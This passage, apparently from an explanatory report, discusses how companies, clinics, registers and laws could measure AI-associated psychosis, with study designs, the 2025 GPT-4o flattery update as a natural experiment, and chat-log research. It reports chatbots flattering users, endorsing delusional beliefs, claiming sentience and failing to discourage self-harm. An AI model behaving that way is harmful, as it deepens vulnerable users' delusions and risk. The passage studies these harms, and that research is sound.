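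A larger sample also does not remove bias. If people use chatbots heavily because they are already falling ill, even a study of 12 million people will produce an estimate that is very precise but wrong.

### What companies could report

OpenAI has published the share of users its system flagged in a single week. A more useful report would give the number of distinct people flagged each week and over a year, and show how many of each week's users had not been flagged in the previous twelve months. If 70,000 of 560,000 flagged users were new each week, the yearly total of new people would be about 3.6 million. If only 10,000 were new, it would be 520,000. An account opened last month doesn't have twelve months of history to check, so the company should count recent accounts separately.

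Each count also needs a denominator. A count of 5,000 flagged people who talk to a chatbot for more than two hours a day is of little use without the total number of users who talk to one that long. The most useful breakdowns are by age band, hours of personal conversation and model version.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows why the model version matters. The researchers took 589 excerpts from real conversations with 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had various models write the chatbot's replies. The rate of delusional behaviour in these replies, such as endorsing an implausible belief or claiming to be sentient, was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, 50.3% for the later GPT-4o and 15.6% for the much newer GPT-5.4. An average over several versions would hide such changes. Conversation length also mattered, as adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate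 of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. But the researchers never fed the new replies back into the conversation, so the test doesn't show how a user would have reacted.

The company should also publish its definition of a flagged person and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, ideally for each age band and language. If it changes either the definition or the classifier, it should report the old and new results side by side.

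### What clinics, registers and surveys could add

Clinicians could ask the same few questions at every first-episode assessment: which chatbots the patient used in the three months before the first symptoms, how many days a week, for how long at a time, and whether they discussed personal matters. Patients are less likely to hear these questions as an accusation if they are asked alongside those about sleep and cannabis. A relative could answer them too.

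Comparison patients need to answer the same questions, because notes like Vanderbilt's can't show how common heavy use is among patients in general. One useful comparison group would be people newly treated for depression, who may share the distress and poor sleep that lead to heavy use. Another would be people from the same area who don't have a mental illness.

Patients and the comparison group should report their chatbot use for the same calendar weeks, because use is growing. Suppose that 5% of patients used a chatbot heavily before they fell ill, and that 5% of everyone else did so in the same weeks. If researchers ask the comparison group about current use six months later, when the share of heavy users has risen to 8%, the odds ratio will be about 0.6, and chatbots will seem to protect people from psychosis.

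National registers already count first episodes across whole populations but don't record chatbot use. They can show whether incidence departs from its earlier trend, especially in the age groups and regions that adopted chatbots first. Even a clear departure could have another cause, since the risk among young Japanese people was already rising before ChatGPT existed.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect the two kinds of record. Clinicians would file brief reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts, which researchers would then link to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. A cohort recruited before anyone fell ill would be better still, because it would include heavy users who stayed well.

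Surveys can reach people who never visit a clinic. They should use the same wording every year, sample the population at random rather than rely on an opt-in panel, and include checks such as a question about a chatbot that doesn't exist. Even so, wrong answers could easily outnumber true reports of something as rare as an AI-associated delusion, as they could in the cult surveys. Clinicians would therefore have to re-interview everyone who reports a delusion, along with a sample of those who don't. Surveys are better suited to measuring exposure, which is far more common.

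### Measuring coercive influence

No existing count measures coercive influence, so researchers would need to build and test a measure. It could combine three things, recorded when a person enters the study and again after three and twelve months.

To measure isolation, researchers could ask participants how many people they see or consult before an important decision, and whether that number fell before or after heavy chatbot use began. To measure obedience, researchers could ask whether participants have acted on a chatbot's advice against their own judgement. They could also have a chatbot give harmless advice that conflicts with a preference the participant stated earlier, and see whether the participant can turn it down. To measure regret, researchers could ask participants at follow-up whether they would make the same decisions again.

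No single sign is enough to identify coercive influence. A person may be isolated because of a recent bereavement, or follow a chatbot's advice because it is good. Regret is the weakest sign, because people also regret choices they made freely, while someone still under the influence may regret nothing. A reasonable rule would count a case only if isolation and obedience both increase during chatbot use, and would treat regret and a relative's account as supporting evidence. Researchers would have to check the rule against clinical interviews, because no one knows how well it would work.

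### Designs that separate cause from coincidence

A *case-control study*, the design Di Forti and colleagues used to study cannabis, compares the past exposure of people who have fallen ill with that of similar people who have not. It is the cheapest way to study a rare outcome. If 8% of the comparison group use chatbots heavily and the true odds ratio is 2.25, about 240 patients and 240 comparison people would be enough to detect the association. But it is hard to tell from a case-control study whether heavy use was an early symptom, so the study needs dated records of both use and symptoms.

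A *self-controlled case series*, a design from vaccine safety research, uses only people who had the outcome and compares different periods in each person's life. Suppose 200 people relapse during a year in which each has eight weeks of heavy chatbot use and 44 weeks of light use. If chatbots made no difference, about 31 relapses would fall in the heavy weeks. If 50 did, the relapse rate in heavy weeks relative to light weeks would be (50/8) / (150/44), or about 1.8. Genes, childhood and other fixed traits can't explain the difference, because each person is compared only with themselves.

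The design doesn't control for causes that change over time, such as a week without sleep. It also fails if early illness increases chatbot use or a hospital stay ends it. Relapses suit it better than first episodes, because they can recur and because doctors are already monitoring the patient. Researchers could exclude chatbot use in the last few weeks before a relapse, when it may already be a symptom.

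Model releases avoid part of this problem because users don't choose when they happen. If a company gives a new model to some regions or accounts two weeks before others, researchers can compare the two groups during those weeks. The comparison is strongest if the company picks the first accounts at random.

In a *randomised experiment*, the company or an independent team randomly assigns users to different settings, such as a less flattering model or one without memory of earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues suggest testing different levels of flattery and different ways of ending a conversation, under supervision and with consenting participants. Giving vulnerable people a version expected to be harmful would be unethical, but researchers could compare the current version with one they expect to be safer.

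A company could collect enough data quickly. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, detecting a 10% relative difference in that rate between two groups takes one week of data from about 2.4 million users in each group. If only 29% of flagged users are true cases, as in one of the hypothetical examples of classifier error, false alarms dilute the difference and each group needs about 27 million users. That is still a small part of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

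Outcome data must also come from outside the conversations. A deluded user who dislikes the safer model may write less or switch to a competitor, and the flagged share will fall even though the person is no better. Morrin and colleagues recommend asking people after a conversation how certain they are, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue. They also recommend recording how people sleep that night. Health records could supply later outcomes.

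### GPT-4o as a natural experiment

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and three days later began to withdraw it. The change was sudden, users hadn't asked for it, and it was soon reversed, so it was close to what an experimenter would want.

Hospitals could not have detected its effect. The Danish region studied by Olsen and colleagues has 1.4 million people and would ordinarily have about four first episodes in four days, so a 10% rise would add an average of less than half a case. The student who thought he could predict the stock market took eight weeks to become severely manic, so any illness that began in those days might not have reached a doctor until June.

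The company's own data could have been much more informative. Assuming 500 million weekly users, of whom 0.07% showed warning signs, the company would have flagged about 350,000 people in an ordinary week. A 1% rise would have added 3,500 people, several times the chance variation between two weeks. The difficulty would have been separating the update's effect from the effects of everything else that changed, including the return to work after Easter, which fell on 20 April.

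To use the episode, researchers would need weekly counts from the same classifier for several months before and after, and the hour at which each account received and lost the update. They would need the same counts for people using OpenAI's other models at the time. They would also need to follow the people first flagged that week, to learn whether the signs disappeared after their accounts lost the update. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so all of this depends on whether it still has the old ones.

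Researchers could also study later model changes. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, then restored GPT-4o for paying users within days after complaints. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The change of default affected almost everyone at once, so researchers could compare how ChatGPT users changed after it with how users of another company's chatbot changed over the same period. Comparing people who went back to GPT-4o with those who stayed on GPT-5 would be a poor test, because the first group was probably more attached to GPT-4o already.

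A company will also overstate its progress if it tests a new model only on conversations that went badly. In the transcripts that Moore and colleagues selected, the rate of delusional behaviour was 86.2% in the original replies, at least 64% of which came from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the rate was 50.3%. Most of that apparent improvement probably comes from selecting conversations that had gone badly.

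### What volunteered reports can detect

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Such schemes work best for rare, distinctive harms that appear soon after people take a drug. They can reveal problems that trials were too small to detect.

Regulators look for combinations of product and harm that are reported more often than expected. One common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*, the share of a product's reports that mention a given harm divided by the same share for other products. If 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 about others, the ratio is 20% / 5%, or 4. This is a reason to investigate that chatbot, but it doesn't mean its users have four times the risk, because the ratio would be the same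 whether the chatbot had 200,000 users or 200 million.

Rates can't be calculated from reports alone, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported and the reports don't show how many people used the product. News coverage can also suddenly increase the number of reports. A reporting scheme for chatbots could still reveal a new theme or a sudden cluster after a release, which the company and hospitals could check against their own counts. The 185 reports that the Human Line Project has collected already serve this purpose on a small scale.

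### What chat-log studies have managed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* shows that people will donate very private conversations. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 19 people gave the study 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. They are apparently the same people whose chats Mehta and colleagues used to study influence in both directions. Some uploaded their logs through a survey, while others gave them through the Human Line Project, which removed names and other identifiers first.

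The collection is much weaker on everything except the messages. Only four participants gave their age or sex, and the researchers had no official diagnoses or later health outcomes. They could not work out which model had written the replies to nine participants. They excluded eight non-English logs, along with logs that were in hard-to-process formats or showed no apparent delusions. The collection also had no comparison group of heavy users who had stayed well.

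The planned study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford would fill part of this gap by recruiting patients and comparing their chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes a UCSF patient who, after several nearly sleepless days, came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself. ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Her log contained both a warning and an encouragement, so a study that counted only one would misjudge the chatbot's role. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant, a risk factor that her medical records could confirm.

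The study is meant to find signs in chat logs that predict a crisis. It will also need logs from patients who had no crisis, because a sign that is equally common in both groups does not help predict one.

### What laws and inquiries already require

Most existing laws concern suicide and self-harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A state office will publish the data. The reports can't give a rate, because one person can receive many referrals and companies don't have to report how many people they referred or how many users they have. The reports also can't cover delusions, because the law limits them to referrals and suicide protocols.

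*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes similar duties in Oregon and Washington from January 2027. Both states require companies to publish the number of referrals each year, and Washington's definition of self-harm protocols includes eating disorders. A rise in any of these counts could mean that more users are in distress, that the company has more users, or that its detector has been made more sensitive.

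New York's AI companion law requires a chatbot to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). No section title in the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) mentions reporting. By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). All twelve require a protocol for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and several also cover other dangers, such as severe emotional crises or violence. The common duties listed in that article do not include counting people with delusions.

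California's Adam's Law goes further for children. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to assess risks to children, accept incident reports from third parties and keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. Companies must also have independent audits by 2029, though those with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. They must publish a summary of each audit, but reports submitted to the attorney general are confidential. An earlier version, summarised by the California Legislature, would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final law does not.

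Adam's Law could be more useful as a natural experiment. From July 2027 it limits children by default to one hour of continuous conversation and two hours a day, so researchers could compare Californian teenagers with those in states without such limits. If the limits applied to two million teenagers, about 540 of them would have a first episode each year at the ordinary rate, which is too few to detect a 10% fall. Weekly counts of warning signs by age and state would be large enough to detect one, but the law doesn't require companies to publish them.

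Two American inquiries asked for more relevant information, but neither set up regular reporting. In September 2025 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to submit special reports within 45 days on how they monitor harm to children and teenagers, including how they test for negative effects before and after release. Outside researchers can use the reports only if the agency publishes them.

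The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) announced a December 2025 letter from 42 attorneys general to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies. Storyboard18 reports that they wanted companies to let independent auditors publish findings without company approval and to treat mental health incidents much like cybersecurity breaches. They asked for commitments by 16 January, but the letter is not a law. Its definition of "delusional output", quoted in MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*, includes anything false or likely to mislead. Giving the wrong date for a battle would meet that definition, so a count of such outputs would be a poor measure of users' delusions.

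In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks that include serious harm to mental well-being. The European Commission must first designate the service, and designating a chatbot's search feature might not give researchers access to users' private conversations with the chatbot. Virginia may legislate more directly. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, the state legislature's technology commission, recommends requiring companies to disclose information to build the evidence base.

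### Privacy, stigma and false flags

Weekly counts by age band offer the best balance between usefulness and the effort and privacy risk involved. Companies already run the classifiers, and totals reveal little about anyone if small groups are left out, as the Danish researchers did with groups of fewer than five. Validation poses the main privacy risk, because people must read a sample of conversations to measure the classifiers' error rates. Reading a few thousand conversations in a secure setting would be far more useful than collecting millions.

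New York's second chatbot law, signed in October 2026, could make it harder to break monitoring data down by age. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must delete users' age data after verification. If they can't keep even a broad age band for each user, they can't report whether teenagers and adults differ.

A false flag can do lasting damage if it leads to a call to a parent or the police, though it harms nobody directly if it is only counted in a statistic. At a specificity of 99.95%, a classifier would wrongly flag about 600,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. In the chat-log study, researchers checked all 133 messages that a model had labelled as violent thoughts and rejected 51 of the labels. Those messages came from people who had reported psychological harm, and the share of false alarms would probably be higher among ordinary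 users, where real threats are rarer. Companies should therefore not use a flag designed for counting to decide whom to report or restrict, at least until a trained person has reviewed the conversation.

Researchers would learn the most from full chat logs linked to health records, but these would also expose the most private information, including the secrets of friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Moore and colleagues found that they could reliably remove identifying details from stretches of up to 20 messages but not from much longer ones, so they did not release the longer histories. Researchers need those longer histories to see a delusion develop. The best compromise is to keep them in a secure research environment, with names stored separately and strict limits on access, as Morrin and colleagues recommend.

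Asking for consent is necessary, but it can distort the result. Suppose heavy chatbot use multiplies the odds of psychosis by 2.25. If patients who used chatbots heavily are half as likely as other patients to share their logs, while people in the comparison group consent at the same rate regardless of use, the study will find an odds ratio of only about 1.1. Stigma could easily produce such a gap, and so could a delusion that the researchers are spies. Researchers could measure the gap by asking people who decline a short anonymous question about their chatbot use, which would barely intrude on their privacy.
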